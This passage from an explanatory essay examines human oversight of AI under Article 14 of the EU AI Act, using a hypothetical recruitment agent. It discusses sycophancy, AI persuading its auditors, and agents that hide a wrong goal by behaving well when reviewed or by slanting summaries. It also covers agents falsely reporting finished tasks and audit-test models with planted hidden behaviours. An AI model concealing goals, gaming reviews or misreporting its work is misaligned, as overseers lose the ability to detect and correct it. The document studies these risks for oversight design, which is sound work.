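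The objection is right about the cause and the cure, but it overlooks that the fault was a general tendency to agree, which OpenAI could not have removed by correcting bad replies one by one. A model that reliably produces agreement will also do so on subjects that no one has tested, and the models that Cheng and colleagues examined affirmed users both in everyday matters and in cases of deception and illegality. Like the CoinRun agent, the models did not simply lack ability. Naveed and Fain's model gave way under pressure far less often when it was instructed to put accuracy first. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

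So a wrong goal will often be a product fault. Calling it a goal helps the provider see that it should not measure success by the quantity the model has learned to maximise. The term is not evidence that a sycophantic model plans anything, and none of these studies found a model that flattered people to escape correction.

### Persuading the overseer

Besides cruder methods such as flattery, a system could steer its overseer with arguments, and current models are very good at that. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them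 world champions, who had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight paid hours and stood to win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI systems moved it a further 4.6 points. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the AI increased donations by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

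The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It still beat the debaters by 4.1 points after they had practised against it, but the difference vanished when the researchers held it to human message lengths and typing speeds. Those limits cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Accuracy mattered little. The number of false claims a persuader made was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

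Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a system with misaligned objectives could use such persuasion on the people who audit it. Their experiments show only that the models can persuade, since the researchers instructed them to. The participants were also online volunteers with no stake in the issue, and a trained overseer might resist better. The results give some support for this, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0).

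Most of the effect also wears off. At a follow-up in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is less reassuring for human oversight than it would be for an election campaign, because an overseer usually decides within minutes of reading the system's explanation. Once the rejections have gone out, it makes little difference that she has stopped believing the explanation.

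Given the finding about volume, an employer could limit how much the recruitment agent may write in defence of a ranking, and have the recruiter record her own view of the leading applicants before reading that defence. Article 14 does not expressly require either step. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, but is addressed to providers of the most capable general models, not employers.

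## Reviewing actions and judging goals

An employer that distrusts its recruitment agent could have the recruiter approve every ranking before it takes effect, so that she could block any that she recognised as bad. But her approvals would reveal little about the agent's goal, because an agent with the wrong goal also produces rankings that deserve approval, and may do so most of the time.

Compulsory approval puts the overseer in the loop. Baum and Laux point out that a person who has to click "approve" on every decision, and does so without real judgment, is not overseeing anything. One person can both approve and oversee, but they warn that taking part in a process can make her lose the critical distance she needs to oversee it.

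### One set of actions, many goals

Suppose the agent ranks applicants for ten warehouse jobs, and each time the most suitable people are also the ones who would stay longest. The recruiter rightly approves all ten rankings, but an agent that ranks by length of stay would have produced the same rankings as one that ranks by suitability. If the best applicants also live nearby, the agent may even be ranking by distance from the warehouse. Ten more rankings of the same kind would not help the recruiter tell which criterion the agent is using.

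The formal version of this problem comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A *reward function* R assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a *policy* π specifies which action the system takes in each situation. Developers normally start with a reward function and train a policy. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that inverse reinforcement learning instead tries to infer the reward function from observed behaviour.

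In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell found that the same observed policy is optimal for a large set of reward functions, a problem they called degeneracy. In the extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere, so every policy is optimal. Their algorithms pick a reward function that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones. That choice depends on a rule of thumb that the observations do not supply.

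More evidence of the same kind does not help, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward function undetermined, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. For a class of problems in which the agent's choices keep some randomness, they solve this by using behaviour under the same reward in sufficiently different environments. Di Langosco and colleagues did something similar when they moved the coin in CoinRun. For the recruiter, the informative rankings are those for posts whose best applicants are likely to leave soon, because ranking by suitability and ranking by length of stay would give different results.

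This remedy assumes that the agent is reasonably good at pursuing its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They were studying how a machine could infer what people want, and people often act against their own aims. They therefore split a policy into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of the agent's skill and bias. A pair of the two fits the observed behaviour if

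p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner makes this equation true. They do so in one line, by choosing a planner that produces π whatever the reward is.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem either. Simplicity here is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair (p, R). One of the simplest pairs rewards the agent for whatever it did, which explains nothing. Any sensible pair (p, R) also has a mirror image (−p, −R) that is about as simple, in which the agent seeks the exact opposite and is consistently wrong about how to get it.

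A single bad ranking is therefore ambiguous. If the agent ranks a strong applicant sixtieth, it may be trying to select for suitability but misinterpreting diplomas, or it may be interpreting them correctly to predict who will stay longest. The recruiter cannot tell an ordinary error from a wrong goal without assuming something about the agent's competence. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and infer that people must share them because people often agree about one another's motives. The recruiter will probably judge the agent by the assumptions she uses for colleagues. These may not suit software, which can read 400 applications accurately and still have learned to look for the wrong thing.

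The theorem holds for any policy, including a computer's, but it limits oversight less than it appears to. The provider can test separately whether the agent reads diplomas correctly, which removes much of the ambiguity. An overseer also does not need to choose between goals that lead to the same behaviour in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows the agent's whole policy and can predict everything it will do, but a recruiter knows only the actions she has reviewed, and goals that fit all of those actions can lead to very different ones next month.

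### What 500 clean actions show

Bayes' rule gives a measure of how much a run of acceptable actions should reassure her. Suppose, with figures invented for the example, that there is a 5% chance that the agent has a wrong goal, and that such a goal shows in 1 of every 1,000 actions she reviews. The rate can be this low even if the agent ranks by length of stay every time, because she will notice only when someone lands so far out of place that a difference of judgment can't explain it. Suppose also that an agent with the right goal never produces such a ranking. After *n* clean actions, the probability of a wrong goal is

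P = (0.05 × 0.999ⁿ) / (0.05 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.95)

For 500 actions, 0.999ⁿ is about 0.61, so an agent with the wrong goal would have a clean record after the review about six times out of ten. The probability that the agent has a wrong goal therefore falls only from 5% to about 3.1%. She would need about 1,650 clean actions to lower it to 1%, and nearly 4,000 to reach 0.1%.

| How often a wrong goal shows in reviewed actions | Probability of a wrong goal after 500 clean actions |
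|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.03% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.8% |
| Never | 5% |

If the agent behaves well whenever she reviews it, its record will be clean whether its goal is right or wrong. The record is then no evidence about the goal, and the probability that the goal is wrong stays at 5% after 500 actions or 500,000. Imperfect concealment can have nearly the same effect. If the agent recognises nine reviews out of ten and shows its goal in 1 of 1,000 actions during the rest, it shows its goal in 1 of 10,000 reviewed actions overall, and 500 clean actions lower the probability only to 4.8%.

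These figures are based on assumptions that favor the recruiter. They assume she notices every sign of a wrong goal. If she misses half of them, the result is 3.9% instead of 3.1%. They also assume each action is a new chance to see the goal. If all 500 rankings are for warehouse jobs where the suitable people are also the ones who stay, most of the rankings add no evidence beyond the first few.

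The employer learns more by choosing revealing cases than by reviewing a larger number of ordinary ones. If it picks posts where a wrong goal would show once in 100 actions, the same 500 reviews almost rule out a wrong goal that the agent isn't hiding. They do not rule out a hidden one, and the agent may infer from an unusual selection of posts that it is under review.

### Harmless steps that add up to harm

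Reviewing actions one at a time can also fail when each action is acceptable on its own. *Article 14 at runtime*, a user's post on a European Commission discussion platform, gives the example of an agent with permission to read, export and delete data. Each operation is routine, but reading, exporting and then deleting an organisation's records can amount to stealing them. The post, which also promotes a monitoring tool, proposes that software assess each consequential action as the agent attempts it, and permit it, block it or send it to a person. This can work only if the software assesses the whole sequence, taking account of the earlier export when it decides whether to allow the deletion. One reader replied that the more fundamental question was why anyone had granted the three permissions together.

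Harm can also build up slowly. The main example in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) is a research-group leader whose AI agent handles her correspondence, dozens of items an hour. The agent declines meetings, each time for a good reason, such as a taken slot or a marginal topic. Over a week, the refusals fall disproportionately on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader considers mentoring one of her main duties and would have objected to this pattern, but she could not see it from any single refusal. Similarly, she might not mind the agent sending an unpublished manuscript to one colleague, but half a dozen such favours put confidential work into circulation.

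This can happen even if the agent didn't learn a wrong goal in training, since it may have followed instructions that didn't mention students. Yet the usual kinds of review handle the case badly. If the leader approves every message, she loses most of the agent's benefit and still sees only one refusal at a time. If she checks the totals each month, some students have already gone without supervision.

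An overseer who looks at patterns also needs her own idea of what a good pattern is. Baum and Laux warn that long use of a system can erode that idea. They describe a clinician overseeing an early-warning system in intensive care who has gradually absorbed the system's predictions into her own understanding of which patients are in danger. She can still override its alerts, but she does so partly on the basis of what she learned from it. Similarly, a recruiter who has worked for two years with rankings by length of stay may come to think that a good applicant is one who will not leave.

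### Control as responsiveness to reasons

Philosophers met a similar problem in the debate on autonomous weapons. Many states and campaigners wanted "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but designers and policy-makers had no detailed account of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that being in the loop is not enough for control, because someone whose job is to press a button when a light comes on may lack the information or the options to influence what happens. Even someone who can influence what happens may lack control if she can't respond appropriately in the circumstances or misjudges what the system can do.

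Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions and derive two conditions from it. *Tracking* requires the system to be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. *Tracing* requires that people be able to trace the outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

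Tracking is the condition that bears on goals. According to Baum and colleagues, a system tracks a reason if it would behave differently were the reason different. Suppose the employer changes a vacancy to require fluent Polish instead of fluent German. An agent that tracks the employer's reasons will reorder the applicants, but one that ranks them by expected length of stay will leave them roughly where they were, unless language affects how long people stay. The employer does not have meaningful control over the agent that ranks by length of stay, even if the stop button works and the agent accepts every override.

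Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, whose work Baum and colleagues build on, add that reasons can be near to an action or distant from it. A driver's intention to brake now is a near reason, and her plan to get home safely rather than quickly is a distant one. A self-driving car can brake, merge and give way faultlessly and still fail to follow that plan. The recruitment agent can fail in the same way. When the recruiter corrects a misread diploma, the agent responds to a near reason by updating the ranking. But no number of successful corrections shows that it responds to the distant reason, the employer's wish to hire suitable people.

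Baum and colleagues also hold that the reasons must really count for or against an action, not merely motivate the person in charge. If an employer wants to hire no one over fifty, an agent that carries out this wish matches the employer's intentions but fails the tracking condition. The condition is therefore stricter than goal alignment with the employer.

The definition of meaningful human control thus includes something close to alignment. It describes what a controllable system would be like and explains why a stop button alone does not amount to control, but it does not establish whether a particular system meets the condition. An overseer can test for tracking by changing the vacancy, but an agent that conceals a wrong goal and recognises the test will reorder the applicants just as an aligned agent would.

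### A normative agenda before the agent acts

Baum and colleagues turn tracking into a working procedure. They develop the anticipatory control that Baum and Laux describe, under which the overseer asks whether the limits on the agent's decisions are the right ones, rather than whether a particular decision was acceptable. Baum and colleagues intend it to complement intervention during use, not replace it.

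The person in charge writes a *normative agenda*, an explicit, revisable statement of the terms on which she delegates work to the agent. It covers the agent's purposes, the boundaries of its authority, the considerations it must weigh when no rule settles a case, and when it must hand a case to a person. The recruitment agent's purpose might be to rank applicants by suitability for the post. A boundary might forbid it to use parental-leave records, and a consideration might be that a career break is not in itself a weakness. The agent might also have to refer any ranking that puts a fully qualified applicant in the bottom half.

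The procedure has three phases. In *specification*, the person writes the agenda, possibly after trying drafts on a simulated agent. At *runtime*, the agent plans and acts within it. In *inspection*, she compares many of the agent's actions with the agenda and revises it. The research-group leader would discover in this phase that she cares more about students' requests than her agenda indicated. Baum and colleagues describe the process as a spiral because the revised agenda governs the next round.

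They require the system's design to meet three conditions. *Articulability* means that the system can represent the agenda as reasons that allow exceptions and can outweigh one another. A default such as "decline unsolicited media requests" should give way if the journalist turns out to be an old collaborator, and a closed list of rules can't anticipate every such case. *Inspectability* means that a person can use the records to compare the agent's conduct over time with the agenda, and that the records are in a form she can manage. A million machine-readable justifications would not meet this condition even if all were correct. *Modifiability* means that her revisions reliably change the agent's behaviour before the next inspection. A system that needs complete retraining for each change does not qualify.

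The procedure can fail in four ways. In a specification failure, the agenda is incomplete or unsuitable, for example because the employer wrote "find people who will do well here" without defining "do well". In a translation failure, the agenda is adequate, but the system does not turn it into a form that the agent can take up. For example, it might reduce the whole document to one score for "fit". In a compliance failure, the agent departs from the agenda during use. In an inspection failure, nobody properly compares the agent's conduct with the agenda, because they are careless or the records don't allow it.

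An agenda would supply an independent standard for judging what the system does, which Article 14 does not expressly require. Baum and colleagues think Article 14 leaves room for such a standard. They read "unexpected performance" in paragraph 4(a) as referring, for agents, to patterns over many actions. In their view, the deployer's duties in Article 26 could include writing the agenda, while Article 14 would require the provider to build a system that can work with one.

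The account is narrower than the Act in that it covers only a single person who delegates work to an agent. Baum and colleagues say that it does not yet extend to institutions or to several people who share the oversight, but most deployers of high-risk systems will be organisations. In a personnel department, the director, the recruiters and the works council may all have different views of what "suitable" means, and someone would have to settle these differences before the agent had an agenda to follow.

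### Whether the agent takes up the agenda

Baum and colleagues name three kinds of mechanism that can make an agent follow a written agenda. Alignment shapes the agent's dispositions. Internal containment puts limits inside its decision process, such as a gate on which tools it may use. External containment surrounds it with isolated environments, monitors and automatic alarms. The agenda is an input to these mechanisms and cannot substitute for them. If none of them makes the agent responsive to the agenda, Baum and colleagues write, the person who wrote it has stated her intentions but is not exercising anticipatory oversight.

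The proposal therefore relies on the agent being aligned, or on containment strong enough to make up for misalignment. It is still useful against a wrong goal that the agent does not hide. Suppose the agenda requires ranking people by suitability, but the records of several hundred rankings show well-qualified people near the bottom. Inspection can expose the agent's failure to comply, and the provider can retrain it. The employer is much more likely to notice the failure this way than if a recruiter approved one ranking at a time without a written standard.

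A concealed wrong goal is also a compliance failure, but one that makes the inspection unreliable, because the person inspects logs and the agent's own justifications for its choices. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that inspection is more than rationalisation after the fact only if the reasons a system's outputs respond to can explain those outputs faithfully. If the agent gives false reasons for its rankings, its justifications will match the agenda, and the recruiter may spend months refining the agenda when it has no influence on most of the agent's decisions. Baum and colleagues concede that agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control, but they expect their design demands to make this illusion easier to identify. That is plausible if the overseer is careless, but much less so if the records are false.

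Managers can't see into their employees' minds either, yet delegation mostly works. Baum and colleagues attribute this to the employee's professional training and unwritten understanding of the organisation, and to the manager's ability to talk over a suspected misunderstanding with her. An AI agent has no such background, and a conversation may not change its underlying dispositions. They cite a study of agents in live use, some of which reported that they had completed a task when the state of the computer showed that they had not. These false reports are a reason not to rely on an agent's own account of its work, though they don't establish that the agents had concealed goals.

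External containment depends least on the agent's good faith. If the recruitment agent has no access to the system that sends rejections, it can't send any, whatever its goal or its reports. But containment only rules out particular actions. It can't make the agent rank applicants by suitability, which is what the employer bought it to do.

Baum and colleagues conclude that current agents appear to meet the three design demands only in a trivial sense. They argue that if high-risk agents need anticipatory oversight and present systems can't support it, organisations should postpone using such agents instead of relaxing the demands. Because of the proportionality rule in Article 14(3), they leave open whether using the agents anyway would breach the article.

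## How well people catch ordinary errors in AI output

The agent that makes ordinary errors, such as misreading a foreign diploma, is the easiest of the three to oversee, because the recruiter can correct any mistake she notices. Research on people who check automated systems suggests that she will catch some of these mistakes, miss many and add a few of her own.

### Hits, false alarms and the reviewer's threshold

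Signal detection theory measures how well people tell a signal from noise, such as a tumour from a harmless shadow on a scan. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to oversight by treating the system's errors as the signals. The *hit rate* is the share of errors that a reviewer flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that she flags.

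The theory assumes that every output gives her some evidence that it is wrong, and that she flags it when the evidence passes her *threshold*. How well she can tell errors from correct outputs is her *sensitivity*, written d′. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, define it as the distance between the average evidence for signals and for noise. If the evidence follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both cases, and her threshold lies *x* standard deviations above the average for correct outputs, then

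hit rate = Φ(d′ − x) and false-alarm rate = Φ(−x)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose, with invented figures, that the recruitment agent has entered 1,000 qualifications and got 50 of them wrong.

| Reviewer | d′ | x | Errors caught, of 50 | Correct entries flagged, of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 1.5 | 0.75 | 39 | 215 |
| Trusting | 1.5 | 2.0 | 15 | 22 |
| Trusting, with better information | 2.5 | 2.0 | 35 | 22 |

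A warning not to trust the agent may make the trusting reviewer behave like the suspicious one, who catches 24 more errors but also queries 193 more correct entries. If the employer instead shows her a scan of each diploma beside the agent's entry, her sensitivity rises, and she catches 20 more errors with no extra false alarms. The awareness of automation bias that Article 14 requires probably has mostly the same effect as the warning.

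The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that simple accuracy measures often confound the two quantities. In this example, a recruiter who approves everything without looking judges 95% of the entries correctly, while the suspicious reviewer judges only 77% correctly.

Langer and colleagues count unfair outputs as errors too, but someone must choose a standard of fairness. If the recruiter flags a shortlist of eight men and two women, her flag is a hit under a standard that requires equal numbers of men and women, but it may be a false alarm under one that only forbids the agent to use gender.

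### Automation bias in the cockpit and in the AI Act

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two kinds of mistake that automation bias causes. In an *omission error*, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. The recruiter makes this error if the agent skips a page of a CV and she doesn't look for it. In a *commission error*, a person follows the system's wrong advice even though other evidence contradicts it. The recruiter makes this error if the agent calls an applicant unqualified and she rejects him with his valid diploma open on her screen.

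The best-known evidence comes from flight simulators. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives an error rate of around 55% in scenarios where people could have checked the information they needed. The figure appears to come from a 1998 paper by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues, in which airline pilots missed about that share of the failures that no alert announced. Telling pilots they would be held accountable for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

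The pilots each faced only a handful of planted failures, so the percentage is a poor guide to how many misread diplomas a recruiter would miss. A 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick is more useful because it had a comparison group. People who monitored a simulated flight with a reliable but imperfect aid did worse than people who had no aid, which suggests that the aid caused some of the misses.

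According to the studies Green reviews, training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and the bias persists even when people are explicitly told to verify the system. Experience may not eliminate it either. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even though they used the algorithm repeatedly and had an explanation of how it worked.

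Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the AI Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They object that the Act makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, when the duty should fall on the deployer instead or as well. The bias arises in the deployer's workplace, where, for example, an employer decides how many applications a recruiter must get through in a day.

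Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that anyone could prove a breach. To show that automation bias distorted a decision, a regulator would need to know what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, and many decisions have no agreed right answer. There may be none for how to rank two good applicants, for example, though there is one for what a diploma says. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to current research on the bias and hold both provider and deployer accountable.

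### What people do when they can override

Green reviewed 41 policies and related documents from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a computer makes alone, 14 stress the discretion of the official who uses the algorithm, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". He concludes that most research gives little reason to expect any of these approaches to work. An agency can satisfy the restrictions by having someone sign off on every output, and officials who do use their discretion often use it badly.

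His examples show people trusting an algorithm too much and overriding it in the wrong cases. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in the United States regularly depart from the scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date, but they often do so to detain people recommended for release, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

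Explanations of an algorithm's output do not reliably help people catch its errors. Some studies in Green's review found that explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, in one case even when the explanations had no basis in how the algorithm worked.

One exception is Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screen calls about child neglect overrode many erroneous risk scores. They presumably had the caller's account to compare with the score, whereas a police officer looking at a facial recognition match often has little other evidence.

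Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment of a particular decision, so his criticism applies to real-time oversight. His alternative resembles the guidelines' human-in-command arrangement. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and win public approval.

He also complained that no policy defined "meaningful". The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), has since defined meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. By that definition, a recruiter's oversight is meaningful only if it improves the decisions, and someone would have to measure whether it does.

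A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, which Gaube and colleagues cite, pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together across many tasks. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Adding a person tended to help when the person was the better performer and to hurt when the AI was. But these experiments measured average performance. A recruiter who makes the agent's rankings slightly worse overall could still prevent its most harmful mistakes, which is closer to what Article 14 requires of her.

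### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested oversight in conditions close to the recruiter's. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game about repaying a loan. They trained models to predict how well each person did. Then 1,411 personnel and banking professionals each made 12 choices between pairs of these "applicants".

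About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "generic" AI that considered gender and nationality and strongly favoured men. The rest had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told AI users which kind they had, showed them how much each characteristic counted, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They paid each professional according to the performance of one of the applicants that professional chose.

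The professionals followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their choices but not nationality bias, and human oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic AI. The Commission's summaries describe this result differently. The EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, while the EU Policy Lab (2025) wrote that they were just as likely to follow it whether or not it was programmed for fairness. Both descriptions fit the 55% figure, because someone who ignored the AI could still agree with it about half the time.

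So the experiment is weak evidence of blind trust and better evidence that the professionals could not, or did not, separate good advice from bad. They rejected the generic AI's advice and the fair AI's advice at the same rate, 45%. If rejecting the generic AI's advice counts as a hit and rejecting the fair AI's as a false alarm, their sensitivity was zero. This measure is rough because much of the generic AI's advice was probably unobjectionable.

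The generic AI also wasn't making ordinary errors, because gender and nationality helped it predict. Its hiring model was 91% accurate, compared with 85% for the fair one, though both figures may be too high because Gaudeul and colleagues did not use a separate test set. Professionals whose pay depended on performance therefore had a reason to follow it. In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI, which an employer could provide fairly cheaply.

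### Rarer errors and less practised reviewers

A more accurate agent can make each remaining error harder to catch. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c*ₘ the cost of missing an error and *c*ᶠ the cost of a false alarm. A reviewer who wants to keep the total cost down should flag an output only if the evidence in front of her is more likely to come from an error than from a correct output by at least the factor

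((1 − p) / p) × (cᶠ / cₘ)

Suppose a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm and the reviewer's sensitivity is 1.5. If 5% of the agent's entries are wrong, she catches about 78% of the errors at her best threshold. If only 0.5% are wrong, she catches about 22%, because a lower threshold would produce too many false alarms. The employer is still better off with the more accurate agent, which leaves about 4 uncorrected errors per 1,000 entries instead of 11. But an applicant whose diploma that agent misreads is much less likely to have the error caught.

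This calculation assumes that the reviewer keeps trying as hard as before. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that people have less reason to pay attention as an AI improves, so people working with a better AI can get worse results. He tested this on 181 professional recruiters who reviewed 44 CVs. Some recruiters received AI recommendations, whose quality he varied at random. Those with the better AI assessed the applications less accurately than those with the worse one.

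Over months or years, reviewers can also lose the skill they need for review (*deskilling*). Gaube and colleagues attribute this to reduced practice, missing feedback and the habit of leaving the thinking to the system. One study they cite, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), followed doctors in Poland who had started to use AI in colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without it, they found a precancerous growth in 22% of examinations, compared with 28% before the AI was introduced. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the drop.

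An employer usually buys such a system because it does part of the job better than the staff do. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out the irony that the system is then overseen by the people whose imperfections it was meant to overcome. Green adds that judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one. A recruiter who has stopped reading applications herself has to judge the system's predictions while getting less practice at making her own.

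### Approval fatigue

Many AI agents ask the user's permission at each consequential step, so users have many requests to review. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe *approval fatigue*, in which users who approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests.

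Much of the evidence about fatigue comes from users' own reports. Approval rates would not show whether users had stopped paying attention, because a user who reads everything will also approve nearly everything if the agent is good. If 98 of an agent's 100 requests are sound, a perfect reviewer would approve 98 and a slightly inattentive one might approve 99. Under official guidance that Green cites, a decision may count as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Applied strictly, that guidance would penalise careful reviewers of accurate systems.

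Mitchell and colleagues suggest more informative measures. An employer can check whether the recruiter's review time drops while her approval rate stays constant, or whether she spends no more time on complicated cases than on simple ones. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that a manager could misuse the data.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine's user judges a list of results, whereas an agent's user has to authorise actions within a long plan already under way. This difference shows that experience with search engines is little help, but it doesn't show that people can't learn the new task.

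When tired reviewers approve work that contains ordinary errors, they can also help give the agent a wrong goal. If a developer trains the agent on approvals as a sign of success, it may learn to produce confident summaries that people approve quickly. OpenAI had a similar problem when it trained GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up ratings.

### Conditions under which oversight works

Gaube and colleagues describe what an overseer needs in order to do better than this. To monitor a system, she must have the relevant information, notice it, and interpret it correctly. To intervene, she must be able to act, and at least one available action must be feasible in the time she has.

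The information should come from a source other than the system's own account. The recruiter needs the diploma itself, because the agent's summary would repeat the agent's misreading. Training helps her use what she sees, for instance by teaching her the names of foreign degrees and telling her afterwards which of her corrections were right. She also needs the authority to reorder a ranking without asking anyone, and managers who don't undermine that authority. Gaube and colleagues warn against productivity targets that reward accepting the system's output quickly.

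Time is perhaps the easiest condition to check. If reviewing one application properly takes three minutes, reviewing 400 takes 20 hours. A recruiter with two hours can spend 18 seconds on each application or review 40 properly. If she picks the 40 at random, she will see only about a tenth of the errors, so she should start with the applications where errors are most likely, such as those with foreign qualifications.

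Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave the checking to the other. This is evidence that the framework helps organisations find gaps in their plans, but not that it helps them catch more errors.

A few specific measures have more direct support. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm when they had to reach a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend this, along with breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without the AI. They note, however, that users may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance.

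They also recommend planting known errors in the agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. The employer can then estimate her hit rate, which Article 14 does not require. Suppose the employer plants 40 misread diplomas and she catches 24. Her hit rate is about 60%, although with so few cases it could plausibly be from 45% to 74%. If she corrected 30 real errors over the same period, the agent probably made about 50, and she missed about 20. The estimate is sound only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

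A figure like this is a more realistic starting point for the harder cases than assuming that the recruiter notices every sign of a fault, as the earlier calculation about 500 clean actions did. But it applies only to faults the employer knows how to plant. The employer can fake a misread diploma because it knows what the diploma says. To test her in the same way on an agent that ranks by length of stay, the employer would first have to suspect that an agent might do so.

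## Whether reviewing outputs can reveal a wrong goal

Some AI systems act only through what they write. Suppose the employer stops the recruitment agent from sending messages and has it only write two sentences about each applicant and suggest a ranking. The agent's goal can now affect applicants only through what the recruiter reads, so a careful reader might seem able to discover a wrong goal.

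A reviewer is in a good position to spot a misread diploma, because it puts a false statement in front of her. But an agent can pursue a wrong goal without stating anything false. For example, an agent that ranks applicants by how long they are likely to stay may write that one "has worked in several settings" and that another, with much the same career, "has changed jobs often". It may mention one applicant's prize and omit a similar prize from another's summary. When two applicants are about equally good, it may put the one more likely to stay first somewhat more often than not. A fair-minded colleague could have made any one of these choices.

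Researchers have built language models with faults of this kind to practise finding them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another is to give only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic while treating everyone else normally, which a reviewer could not infer from a single encouraging reply.

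### What a reviewer's flags are worth

Suppose the wrong goal shapes 100 of 10,000 summaries, and the recruiter flags 70% of these and 5% of the others. She then flags 70 affected summaries and 495 unaffected ones, so only about one in eight of her flags is correct. Most of her flags are false alarms because unaffected summaries are 99 times as common.

A second recruiter could reread the flagged summaries without knowing why her colleague flagged them. If she has the same detection and false-alarm rates as her colleague, and their mistakes are independent, she will confirm 49 of the tilted summaries and about 25 of the sound ones, so two-thirds of the flags she confirms will be right. Two stages of review can therefore find a rare fault if it is visible in the outputs.

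If the tilted summaries look just like the others, the recruiter will flag 5% of them, the same rate as for the rest. Only 5 of her 500 flags will then be right, and she would do as well by picking summaries at random.

| | Tilted summaries flagged, of 100 | Sound summaries flagged, of 9,900 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible tilt, one reviewer | 70 | 495 | 12% |
| Visible tilt, second reviewer confirms | 49 | 25 | 66% |
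| Invisible tilt, one reviewer | 5 | 495 | 1% |
| Invisible tilt, second reviewer confirms | 0 or 1 | 25 | 1% |

More training or time would not help readers detect an invisible tilt, because the text contains no difference for them to notice. Checking the applicants' files would help with an omission, because the missing prize is in the file. It would help less with framing, and hardly at all with the order of two applicants who really are about equal.

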